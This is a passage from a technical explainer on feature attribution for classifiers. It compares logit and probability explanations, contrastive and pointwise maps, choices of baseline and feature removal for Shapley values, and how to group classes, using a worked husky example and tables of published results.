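In the dog example, adding 3 × ears to all three logits raises them from (4, 1, 1) to (7, 4, 4). The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change. This is true for every input, so the two classifiers always make the same predictions. The pointwise explanation of the husky changes from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 4), which makes the ears the top feature. The contrasts remain (0, 2, 1) and (3, 1, −1), because the extra 3 cancels in the subtraction.

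Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give the general argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of that function, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) confirmed on a standard image network that such a change can distort the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits without changing those computed from probabilities.

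The loss is the same with or without the added function, so training doesn't favor either version. A trained network's logits may therefore have a shared part even though nobody added one deliberately. That part might happen to be harmless, but one can't infer this from the network's accuracy.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit maps usually look so sensible if they could be anything. They answer that the logits can also serve as a model of the images. If we treat exp(z_t(x)) as proportional to the joint probability of image x and class t, Bayes' rule gives the ordinary softmax. With equally common classes, the slope of the husky logit is then the slope of ln p(x | husky), where ln p(x | husky) measures how typical the image is of a husky under this implicit model.

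The slope of any logit splits into two parts accordingly. One part is Σₖ pₖ ∇zₖ, which all classes share, and the other is the slope of the log-probability. For the husky,

(2, 1, 1) = (1.864, 0.864, 1) + (0.136, 0.136, 0).

The shared part describes what makes the input a more likely picture of any kind, and only the second part concerns the choice between classes. Most of the pointwise map is shared, including the whole score for the ears.

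To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks with an extra penalty that brings the implicit model closer to the real distribution of images. The logit gradients became more structured and explanatory when this alignment improved, and less so when they weakened it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 78.0 per cent for the ordinary network to 72.2 per cent for one trained with the penalty. They add that a deletion test that tracks the logit also measures the implicit model, and recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy instead.

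A defender of logit maps can accept all of this and say that they wanted to know what is typical of the class. A map that leaves out the snout because shih-tzus also have one doesn't help someone who wants to find the dog in the picture. The evidence partly supports this defence. Wang and Wang conclude that logit explanations locate objects better, that probability explanations show more of the contrast, and that the choice should depend on the purpose. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also reports better localisation from logits for gradient-based and integration-based methods. On its overall scores, integration-based methods do better with logits and Grad-CAM-type methods do better with probabilities.

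The argument from shifted logits shows that a pointwise map doesn't explain why the model chose this class, though the map can still show what raises this class's score. Someone who asks "why husky?" could want either explanation, but most users of a classifier probably want the first.

### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang compared their weighted contrast with two simpler ones. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes' explanations, and max contrast subtracts only the explanation for the highest-scoring other class. The other classes have equal scores in the original dog example, so we cover the dog's ears to make the scores differ. The input is then (1, 1, 0), and the logits are 3 for the husky, 1 for the shih-tzu and −1 for the cat.

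| Contrast | Snout | Facial mask |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Max (shih-tzu only) | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Weighted | 0.36 | 1.88 |

Mean contrast still gives the cat half the weight, though the model assigns it almost no probability, while max contrast gives it none. With 200 classes, the plain average is so diluted that Wang and Wang's mean-contrast maps look almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps. The drawback of max contrast is that when the two leading classes are each other's strongest rival, their maps are exact negatives and a third candidate has no influence on either.

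Their first experiment used nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. For each explanation, they changed every pixel very slightly in the direction the explanation marked as favouring the target class. The weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy most. Larger increases in the logit did not reliably come with larger increases in probability or accuracy.

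The second experiment applied Grad-CAM and a related method to five sets of closely related classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang kept only the images whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, so that each image had a plausible alternative class. They blurred all but the pixels with positive scores, or all but those with negative scores, and measured each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment on the birds with their own code in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives both sets of results for Grad-CAM.

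| Pixels left sharp | Class explained | Share before (original / repeat) | Pointwise map (original / repeat) | Weighted contrast (original / repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Most probable | 0.710 / 0.712 | 0.752 / 0.747 | 0.845 / 0.858 |
| Positive | Second | 0.290 / 0.288 | 0.406 / 0.461 | 0.776 / 0.759 |
| Negative | Most probable | 0.710 / 0.712 | 0.440 / 0.428 | 0.248 / 0.271 |
| Negative | Second | 0.290 / 0.288 | 0.418 / 0.402 | 0.137 / 0.199 |

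In the last row, only the evidence against a class is left, which should lower that class's share. But with the pointwise map, the second class's share rose from 0.290 to 0.418, because the map had marked as negative some pixels that counted even more against the other bird. For one photograph, the network gave a probability of 0.731 to northern fulmar and 0.221 to black-footed albatross. Blurring the pixels each map marked as counting against the albatross should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 0.013 with ordinary Grad-CAM and rose to 0.835 with the weighted contrast.

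Eriksson and colleagues closely reproduced the numerical results, but not the heat maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas than the original figures, and they could not trace the cause because the paper doesn't describe how the maps were drawn. They also found an error in the equation for the first experiment and learned from the original authors that the actual pixel limit was three times the published one. On vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, contrastive Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense. A method that follows the network's attention from layer to layer worked better.

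Eriksson and colleagues object mainly to how the maps are evaluated. Every test scores a map by what happens to the probability, and the weighted contrast is the gradient of the probability, so one would expect it to beat the gradient of something else. The experiments therefore confirm that logits and probabilities are different targets, which the algebra already implies, but they can't show which target a user should care about. Eriksson and colleagues also note that explaining the probability was not new, since the original Grad-CAM paper mentions it. They see the contribution as the proof that explaining the probability amounts to a weighted contrast.

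Eriksson and colleagues also tested the images that Wang and Wang had left out, those on which the second class had a probability below 0.1. The most probable class's share started at 0.985. With only the positive pixels left sharp, it was practically the same for the pointwise map (0.981) and the weighted contrast (0.979). The negative pixels still differed somewhat, with 0.442 against 0.351. They suggest that many unlikely classes share the weight and their explanations cancel out, and that explanations of high logits tend to be larger. This matters in practice because trained classifiers are often very confident. Naming a foil avoids averaging over the other classes. For example, if a model classifies a husky as a wolf with high confidence, one can still ask why it predicted wolf rather than husky.

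### Maps that hardly depend on the class

A method that gives nearly the same map for two competing classes can't help anyone tell those classes apart. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tests for this by drawing one map for the most probable class and another for the second most probable, taking the top 5 per cent of pixels in each, and measuring the overlap. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below one half. The paper applies the test to six methods on four convolutional networks, using ImageNet images that each network had classified correctly.

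Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on the other three networks. Three of its variants passed on two or three networks, and a fourth passed only on DenseNet. When Williamson and colleagues read the maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM and three of the variants failed on DenseNet too.

Their own method, CASE, passed everywhere. It finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. It then removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction as this average, and finishes with a ReLU. In symbols, with g for the target's gradient and h for the average, it keeps

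g − (g·h / h·h) × h.

CASE uses a projection, not a subtraction. With the shih-tzu as the only rival in the dog example, g is (2, 1, 1), h is (2, −1, 0), and the projection gives (0.8, 1.6, 1). The snout keeps a positive score although it does nothing to separate the two dogs. Adding 3 × ears to every logit changes the result to (−0.14, 2.07, 0.79), so Srinivas and Fleuret's argument also applies to CASE, though it does not apply to a plain difference of logits.

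The overlap test also has limits. A program that picked pixels at random would pass it easily, with an overlap of about 5 per cent. A large overlap isn't always a fault, either. The snout is the strongest evidence for both the husky and the shih-tzu, so two correct pointwise maps should both highlight it. The test finds methods that are unsuitable for contrastive questions, but it doesn't show that their answers to pointwise questions are wrong.

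As a second check, to guard against random maps, Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5 per cent of pixels and measured the fall in the model's confidence. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet, and significantly better than two of them on ConvNeXt. On VGG, masking the pixels chosen by CASE lowered confidence by 0.132 on average, against 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. (They write that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE there, but their table lists a smaller drop for it, 0.102.) They explain the VGG result by noting that removing evidence shared by several classes can reduce confidence more than removing evidence that distinguishes them. This seems right, and it makes a drop in confidence a poor measure of a contrastive map, a problem that contrastive metrics try to correct.

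### Splitting a contrast into its two halves

A contrastive score of zero is ambiguous, as the snout shows. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore reports two numbers for each feature: P, its effect on the target's logit, and Q, its effect on the foil's logit with the sign reversed. The contrastive score is P + Q. For "husky rather than shih-tzu", the three features in the dog example illustrate the three main patterns.

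| Feature | P | Q | P + Q | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 2 | −2 | 0 | Shared: supports both classes |
| Facial mask | 1 | 1 | 2 | Directly contrastive: supports one, counts against the other |
| Pointed ears | 1 | 0 | 1 | One-sided: affects only the target |

Visser and colleagues use concepts rather than pixels as features. For each target class, an algorithm breaks the activations in a late layer of ResNet-50 into ten recurring patterns, and people can get an idea of what each pattern stands for by looking at crops from training images. Visser and colleagues then apply Integrated Gradients to the difference of logits, with the absence of all ten concepts as the baseline.

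Their main example is the beagle against the English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts, number 2, has a strongly negative score, so it favours the foxhound even though it came from the beagle class. Concept 9 is important for beagles in general but matters much less for this pair. Many concepts have a large P and a large negative Q, which suggests that they stand for something like "hound" and support both breeds. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more concepts raise the beagle's logit and barely change the ridgeback's. A plausible reason for the confusion between beagles and foxhounds is therefore that the model has little evidence that separates them.

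To check the scores, Visser and colleagues removed the two top-ranked concepts for each of 202 class pairs and measured the change in the logit difference. The contrastive ranking moved this difference in the predicted direction more than a random ranking did. It also did better than the usual single-class ranking, most clearly for concepts that favour the foil. They warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, because rebuilding the activations from ten concepts loses information, but the order and signs held up.

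However, the comparison with the usual ranking changes two design choices at once. That ranking comes from an earlier method that scores concepts by how much of the variation in the output they account for, so its scores can't be negative. Some of the advantage may therefore come from allowing negative scores rather than from the contrast. Running Integrated Gradients on the beagle logit alone would separate the two effects, and the P values already contain the information needed to do this.

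Another test asks whether the top concepts are specific to the pair or just reflect a broader category. Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts and measured the change in the pair's logit difference and the change in a group contrast, such as dogs against all other classes. They divided the first change by the sum of both, so a value near 1 means the concepts matter mainly to the pair, and a value near 0 means they matter mainly to the group. For the beagle and the foxhound, the value was low when the group was dogs or carnivores. It tended to rise with broader groups and more distant foils, a trend that appeared across all 12 target classes they tried. These results fit the idea that the two hounds share most of their evidence, but they are weaker support for the method, because the test has no control to show whether concepts from the usual ranking would follow the same trend.

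### Choosing between words

A language model that predicts the next word is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. A pointwise explanation of its choice has to cover everything about the word at once, including its part of speech, number and meaning. Yin and Neubig made this argument in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). Their contrastive explanations apply gradient and erasure methods to the difference between two words' scores. If a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", one can ask why it didn't choose "crying", and "dog" is then the obvious word to examine. They found that contrastive explanations matched known grammatical evidence better than pointwise ones did, such as the evidence that the verb's subject provides for choosing between "is" and "are".

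Jacovi and colleagues had introduced a contrastive method for text classifiers a year earlier. As Visser and colleagues describe it, the method keeps only the parts of a model's internal representation that separate the prediction from an alternative label. It then alters words or annotated concepts in the text and checks how this reduced representation changes.

Logit differences have since become a common measure in research on language models' internal components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, also from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They scored components by their effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises every name's logit equally scores zero, although it helps the model produce "Mary" instead of "the". With "the" as the foil,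 that component would be among the most important.

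## The comparison input: baselines and removed features

A foil is an alternative output, while a baseline is an alternative input. Asking "Why husky rather than shih-tzu?" compares two classes for the same input, while asking "Why does this animal get a higher husky score than a blank input?" compares two inputs for the same class. Foils and baselines are easy to confuse because changing either one can produce similar scores.

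Suppose we change the dog example's baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), a plain dog that has a snout but no facial mask or pointed ears. The snout no longer differs from the baseline, so the husky scores change from (2, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1). The snout also scores 0 in the contrast with the shih-tzu, (0, 2, 1). But the new scores explain why this animal's husky logit is 2 higher than a plain dog's, and they don't depend on the shih-tzu logit. The mask scores 1 here and 2 in the contrast because the contrast also counts the mask's effect of lowering the shih-tzu logit by 1.

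| Output explained | Baseline (0, 0, 0) | Baseline (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Husky minus shih-tzu | (0, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Husky minus cat | (3, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The bottom row shows how much the baseline can matter even after the user has named a foil. The snout's score for husky over cat falls from 3 to zero when a plain dog replaces the blank input. The scores in the last cell add up to zero because the model scores husky 3 higher than cat for both the plain dog and the full input.

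The reference frame and the baseline are independent choices, since all six combinations make sense. They remain independent even when the baseline is a picture of a shih-tzu, because the user still has to specify which output to explain.

### What a fixed baseline cannot credit

Every Integrated Gradients score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. If the baseline is an all-black image, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels score zero however strongly the model reacts to them. Occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline also give black pixels a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. The darkest part of a husky's mask could be the best evidence in the photograph and still score zero. With a white baseline, the white fur scores zero instead.

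Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examine the choice of baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), using image classifiers as an example. They say that users often overlook this setting, although it can change how one interprets a network. They discuss several ways to choose a baseline and explain what each assumes it means for a feature to be missing.

Whether the blind spot is an error depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent numbers, each equal to 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p = 0.9 and the second with probability q = 0.1. At the input (2, 2), measured against the average output, the first number scores 1 − p = 0.1 and the second scores 1 − q = 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan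 and Najmi had called this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues think the unequal scores are right, because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is unusual, and a value equal to its average does nothing to explain it.

The same defence applies to the black pixels, since zero is their correct score when the question is what makes this image different from a black one. But hardly anyone looks at a saliency map to find that out.

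### Ways to remove a feature

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all require v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so a program has to fill in values for the removed features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) collects the ways 26 published methods do this, and the table lists the main ones. In the table, x_S is the values of the features that stay, S̄ is the set of removed features, X is a random input from the data, and E is an average.

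| What replaces the removed features | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Fixed values b, such as zeros or grey | f(x_S, b_S̄) |
| A blurred copy of the input | f(x_S, blur(x)_S̄) |
| Their averages | f(x_S, E[X_S̄]) |
| One sample x̃ from a generative model that has seen x_S | f(x_S, x̃_S̄) |
| Values from real inputs (marginal distribution) | E[f(x_S, X_S̄)] |
| Values from real inputs that share x_S (conditional distribution) | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] |

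Even the simplest baseline, an input of zeros, involves a choice of colour. Many image classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images, so for them zeros represent that average colour instead of black.

Blurring doesn't fully remove any feature, because the blurred pixels still depend on the originals. Covert and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. LIME has a similar flaw on tabular data. When it removes a categorical feature, it draws a replacement from all the values except the original, so the replacement still carries information about the original.

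The output at the average input can differ from the average output. One example is the model f = x₁x₂, where x₂ always equals x₁ and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average input is (½, ½), where the output is ¼, but the average output is ½ because half the inputs are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0). Covert and colleagues show that filling in averages matches the conditional formula only if the features are independent and the model is linear.

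A program can use the marginal distribution by keeping x_S, copying the other values from a real input, running the model, and averaging over many such inputs. The removed features keep their relation to each other but lose any relation to the features that stay. Some methods also break the relations among the removed features by drawing each one separately, either from its own distribution or uniformly from its range. Drawing the removed features from their conditional distribution given x_S preserves every relation. Deng and colleagues describe fixed, marginal and conditional removal as three choices of the distribution of baseline values.

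### A model that ignores a copied feature

The marginal and conditional distributions give different Shapley values when features depend on each other. Janzing and colleagues show this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which uses only its first feature. The second feature is a copy of the first, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
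|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under marginal removal, the program keeps x₂ = 1 and fills in x₁ from a random input, so the average output is ½. Under conditional removal, it uses only inputs in which x₂ is 1, and in all of those x₁ is 1 too.

With the marginal values, x₂ adds 0 whether it arrives first or second, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. With the conditional values, x₂ adds ½ when it arrives first and 0 when it arrives second, an average of 0.25, and x₁ also gets 0.25. Both pairs sum to 0.5, the rise from the average output. (A fixed baseline of zeros would give 1 and 0.)

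Conditional removal has credited x₂, a feature that the model never uses. Shapley values are supposed to prevent this, since a player who adds nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to the value function v, not to the model f, and that the conditional v changes when x₂ is added to the known features.

### The argument from probability

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with an argument that has roughly five steps:

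1. A trained classifier's output f(x) estimates the probability of a class given all the features.
2. v(S) should therefore estimate the probability of that class given only the features in S.
3. These estimates must obey the laws of probability, including Bayes' rule, across all the sets S.
4. For any given distribution of inputs, only one v does so while agreeing with f when every feature is present. It averages f over the removed features' conditional distribution.
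5. The natural distribution to use is that of the real data.

The fourth step is the theorem that the probability of a class given x_S equals the average of its probability given all the features, weighted by how likely the missing values are given x_S.

Marginal removal breaks this law in the product model, f = x₁x₂ with copied features. The marginal v is ½ with no features present. It is also ½ with x₁ = 1, because x₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it is 0 with x₁ = 0. Someone who held these values as beliefs would be incoherent, because they would expect learning x₁ to lower their estimate from ½ to ¼ on average. The corresponding conditional values are ½, 1 and 0, which are consistent because 1 and 0 average to ½.

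The fifth step is weaker than the fourth. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed baseline is also consistent with the laws of probability, for an imaginary distribution in which every input equals the baseline. Drawing each removed feature separately is consistent with them too, for a distribution in which the features are independent. So the axioms only require some conditional distribution. Preferring the real one is a further assumption, though a reasonable one for anyone who accepts the second step.

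Conditional removal also gives the scores a meaning outside the model. If the classifier is as accurate as its features allow, v(S) is the true probability of the class given only x_S. Covert and colleagues use this to interpret many methods in terms of information. For example, when a method tracks the model's log loss, v(S) measures how much information the known features provide about the correct class. Real models rarely reach that accuracy, so the interpretation is usually approximate.

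### The argument from intervention

Janzing and colleagues reject the second step. They see attribution as a question about what caused a computer program's output, so v(S) should be the output from setting the inputs in S and leaving the others alone. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and intervening to set it. In the copied-feature example, if we observe x₂ = 1, we know that x₁ is 1 as well, but setting the second input to 1 does not change the first input's distribution. The right average for an intervention is therefore the marginal one, which gives x₂ no credit.

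Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers that someone types into the program. The typed numbers cause the output, and a programmer can change x₁ or x₂ alone, however the real features affect each other. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any knowledge of causes in the world.

Janzing and colleagues also argue, contrary to the usual view, that the SHAP software is right to use the marginal distribution. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with the conditional distribution but found it hard to compute, so they substituted the marginal one as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional distribution more closely, which Janzing and colleagues argue makes the software worse.

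Their experiments add little to the argument. They applied both kinds of removal to linear models, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, and measured the error against a known answer, each feature's weight times its distance from the average. Marginal removal had smaller errors. But for a linear model that answer is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so any difference between conditional and marginal removal was counted as an error in conditional removal.

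Covert and colleagues interpret v(S) as a belief based on partial knowledge, while Janzing and colleagues interpret it as the result of a partial intervention. Each formula follows mathematically from its interpretation. Covert and colleagues concede that conditional removal can make a feature the model doesn't use look important, and that other approaches may suit users who care about how the model computes its predictions.

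### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that don't exist. In the copied-feature example, it uses the input (1, 0), although the two features are always equal. With medical records, it could combine one patient's pregnancy with another patient's sex.

This doesn't affect a model that uses only x₁, but it does affect a second model, g = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂). The extra term is zero whenever the features are equal, so g and f agree on every input that can occur. At the impossible input (1, 0), however, g returns 5 and f returns 1. Marginal Shapley values for g at (1, 1) are 1.5 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, compared with 0.5 and 0 for f. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.25 in both models.

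Training can't distinguish g from f because no example shows the difference. The same was true of the function that Srinivas and Fleuret added to every logit. A user who sees the score of −1 will probably think x₂ counted against this prediction, but the score only reflects g's output on an input that nobody will ever give it.

A defender of marginal removal can reply that g does read x₂ and that its behaviour at (1, 0) is a fact about the program. This reply is good if a broken sensor or an attacker could change one feature without the other, because the scores then reveal a real danger. It is much less convincing when the model's users will only see natural inputs.

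Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs but requires an estimate of the conditional distribution. The obvious method is to keep only the dataset rows that match x_S, but Covert and colleagues say this works badly when features are continuous or numerous. For example, if each value of every feature occurs only once in the dataset, any single feature identifies the original input, so v(S) equals f(x) for every set except the empty one. All d features then receive the same Shapley value, whatever the model does.

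Some substitutes assume that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. Others use a generative model trained to fill the gaps, or a second predictor trained to imitate the first when features are missing. Covert and colleagues report that Agarwal and Nguyen added a generative model to occlusion, LIME and a third method, and that performance improved on numerous metrics. But the explanation then depends on two models, so an odd score could come from either.

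A good generative model causes another problem for occlusion. Given the rest of a husky, it may reconstruct the removed facial markings, so the classifier's output barely changes and the markings receive almost no attribution. In the copied-feature example, conditional occlusion gives both features zero attribution because each can be recovered from the other.

### True to the model or true to the data

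*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional removal is right in general. Marginal removal is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while conditional removal is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information.

One of their simulations shows this sharing. The model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the features are independent, both methods return (1, 2, 3). If x₂ and x₃ instead have correlation ρ, the marginal scores stay the same, but the conditional scores become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The conditional scores for x₂ and x₃ are 2.4 and 2.6 when ρ is 0.8, and both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

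Chen and colleagues use a bank that refuses loans as an example of when one should be true to the model. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one.

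Chen and colleagues explain that this follows from the algebra. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal score, so no other ranking could have done better. The test shows that marginal scores are the right ones for someone who can change the model's inputs one at a time. A real applicant may not be able to do that, because taking a second job to raise their income may also change their working hours and debts.

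Their case for being true to the data comes from cancer research. They took gene expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by either kind of Shapley value identified the true genes better than chance, and the conditional values identified more of them at every position in the ranking. For a biologist choosing candidates for the next experiment, it doesn't matter which of two near-identical genes the lasso kept.

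For scientific discovery, the choice of model can achieve part of what conditional removal does. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. This spread the credit over those genes too, so attributions from marginal removal reflected the correlations better.

Their third example shows both the appeal and the drawback of conditional scores. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict whether 25,535 people would die within five years. Marginal removal gave BMI a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it some importance and reduced the scores of the other features.

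If BMI were a protected characteristic such as race, the conditional score would be a useful warning that the model might be relying on a substitute for it. A marginal score of zero would be accurate about the program but could mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find substitutes. However, conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. In the copied-feature example, x₁ scores 0.5 if x₂ is left off the list and 0.25 if it is included, with no change to the model or the input.

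Chen and colleagues think that most applications of explainable AI should be true to the model, because the goal is usually to explain the model. That seems right as a default, but g shows why we should also check how far the filled-in inputs are from real ones.

### Causes in the world

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which also uses interventions but applies them to the features in the world, so changing one feature changes whatever it causes. The value function is v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means setting the features instead of observing them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for setting the model's input values, which don't affect each other.

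In the copied-feature example, the result depends on which feature is the original. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1, and both scores are 0.25, as with conditional removal. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the scores are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal removal.

The method can also split a feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. When x₂ causes x₁, all of x₂'s credit is indirect, which explains why a feature the model doesn't read gets any credit. The method could also help the loan applicant with the second job, because it counts knock-on effects. But it requires a causal account of the features, and Covert and colleagues note that causes in the world are hard to establish from observational data.

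### Choosing whom to compare with

Marginal removal usually draws its replacements from the whole dataset. In *The Explanation Game* (2019), Merrick and Taly instead choose a reference group to suit the question. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan may want a comparison with applicants who were accepted. The full dataset also includes other refused applicants, and comparison with them does little to explain the refusal.

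This works because a marginal Shapley value is the average of the Shapley values for each reference taken alone. In the dog example, suppose the group is the plain dog (1, 0, 0) and a plain cat (0, 0, 1). The husky's scores are (0, 1, 1) against the dog and (2, 1, 0) against the cat, which average to (1, 1, ½). Judging by the average, the snout and the mask matter equally. But the mask matters in both comparisons, while the snout matters only against the cat. It is therefore worth checking the spread of scores within a group before reporting the average.

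Choosing a reference group makes explicit the comparison cases described in Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, a psychological account of explanation that Covert and colleagues also discuss. According to the theory, people judge whether something is normal by comparing it with similar cases they remember or imagine, holding some features fixed and letting others vary.

A group of similar cases also produces fewer impossible combinations of feature values, because its members already share many values with the input. Some impossible combinations remain, and the analyst can pick a group that produces a convenient answer. For example, a bank could keep income out of its explanations by comparing every refused applicant only with people of the same income.

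More recent surveys don't recommend one baseline for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report their baseline along with the scores. They also list baselines that fit particular kinds of data, such as a paraphrase for a sentence or an isoelectric sequence for a protein. A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning as the original, so it suits questions about wording. To find out whether a film review's opinion made the model label it negative, one would need a baseline with a different opinion.

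## Granularity: of the class, of the features, of the cases explained

Papers on attribution use "granularity" for at least three of the design axes: class granularity (husky or dog), the feature unit (pixel or region) and scope (one case or many).

A "fine-grained explanation" can mean several things. For Elisha and colleagues, it explains the class "husky" rather than "dog" in general. In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025), it picks out a bird's head or wings rather than the whole bird. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes single neurons with formulas such as "white cat or dog". Granularity there means the level of the concepts in the formula, which can be objects, parts or colours.

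### The grid and its five questions

Elisha and colleagues cross class granularity with the reference frame to get a grid of five questions. They answer these questions by applying an existing attribution method to a different function, built using only sums and differences of class scores, where f_c is the score of class c.

| Question | Function to explain |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | f_husky |
| Why dog? | Sum of f_c over all dogs |
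| Why husky rather than shih-tzu? | f_husky − f_shih-tzu |
| Why husky rather than other dogs? | f_husky − sum of f_c over the other dogs |
| Why dog rather than cat? | Sum of f_c over all dogs − sum of f_c over all cats |

The question "why husky rather than other dogs?" fits awkwardly into a two-axis grid, because its fact is one class and its foil is a group. Elisha and colleagues place it between the main points of the grid. It would be simpler to record the fact and the foil as two sets, each of which can contain one class or many. The foil is empty for a pointwise question. The two sets can't overlap, though. "Why husky rather than dog?" has no answer, because a husky is a dog.

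A classifier trained on ImageNet has no output for "dog", so someone has to decide which classes make up that group. Elisha and colleagues use WordNet, a database of English that places each noun below more general ones, to find a more general term with at least five ImageNet classes beneath it. If a class has no group that large, they merge it with neighbouring groups until the total reaches five. They name the merged group after the category above it if there is only one, and otherwise combine the names of its parts. Their group "Car" has ten classes: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance.

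The minimum of five classes doesn't settle how broad a group should be. A beagle is a dog, a carnivore and a mammal, and each of these categories contains far more than five ImageNet classes. Hardly anyone will ask about the merged groups, because their names are lists. These problems may not matter much for the benchmark Elisha and colleagues built the groups for, but a user who asks "why dog?" ought to see which classes the program treated as dogs.

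### Adding up class scores

The recipe does not define the class score. In the main text, f_c is a softmax probability, while the worked example for Grad-CAM in the appendix uses logits.

With probabilities, the right score for a group of classes is the sum. In the dog example, the probability that the animal is a dog is the probability of husky plus the probability of shih-tzu, which is 0.955. Logits, however, behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding two logits corresponds to multiplying two probabilities. A sum of logits is high when the input looks like both a husky and a shih-tzu, but a dog only has to be one of them.

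The counterpart for logits of adding probabilities is the log of the summed exponentials,

z_G = ln Σ exp(z_c), summed over the classes c in group G.

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the logit of a group in this way, as do Visser and colleagues. The slope of z_G is the average of the slopes of the group's logits, weighted by each class's share of the group's probability. In the dog example, the weights are about 95 per cent for the husky and 5 per cent for the shih-tzu.

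The next table shows the results of gradient times input for four definitions of a group's score. Each cell lists the scores for the snout, the facial mask and the pointed ears. In the last column, the foil is the shih-tzu and the cat together.

| Group score | Why dog? | Why dog rather than cat? | Why husky rather than shih-tzu or cat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | (4, 0, 1) | (5, 0, −1) | (1, 2, −1) |
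| Mean of logits | (2, 0, 0.5) | (3, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| Log of summed exponentials | (2, 0.91, 0.95) | (3, 0.91, −1.05) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| Sum of probabilities | (0.13, 0.04, −0.05) | (0.26, 0.08, −0.09) | (0.25, 0.25, 0) |

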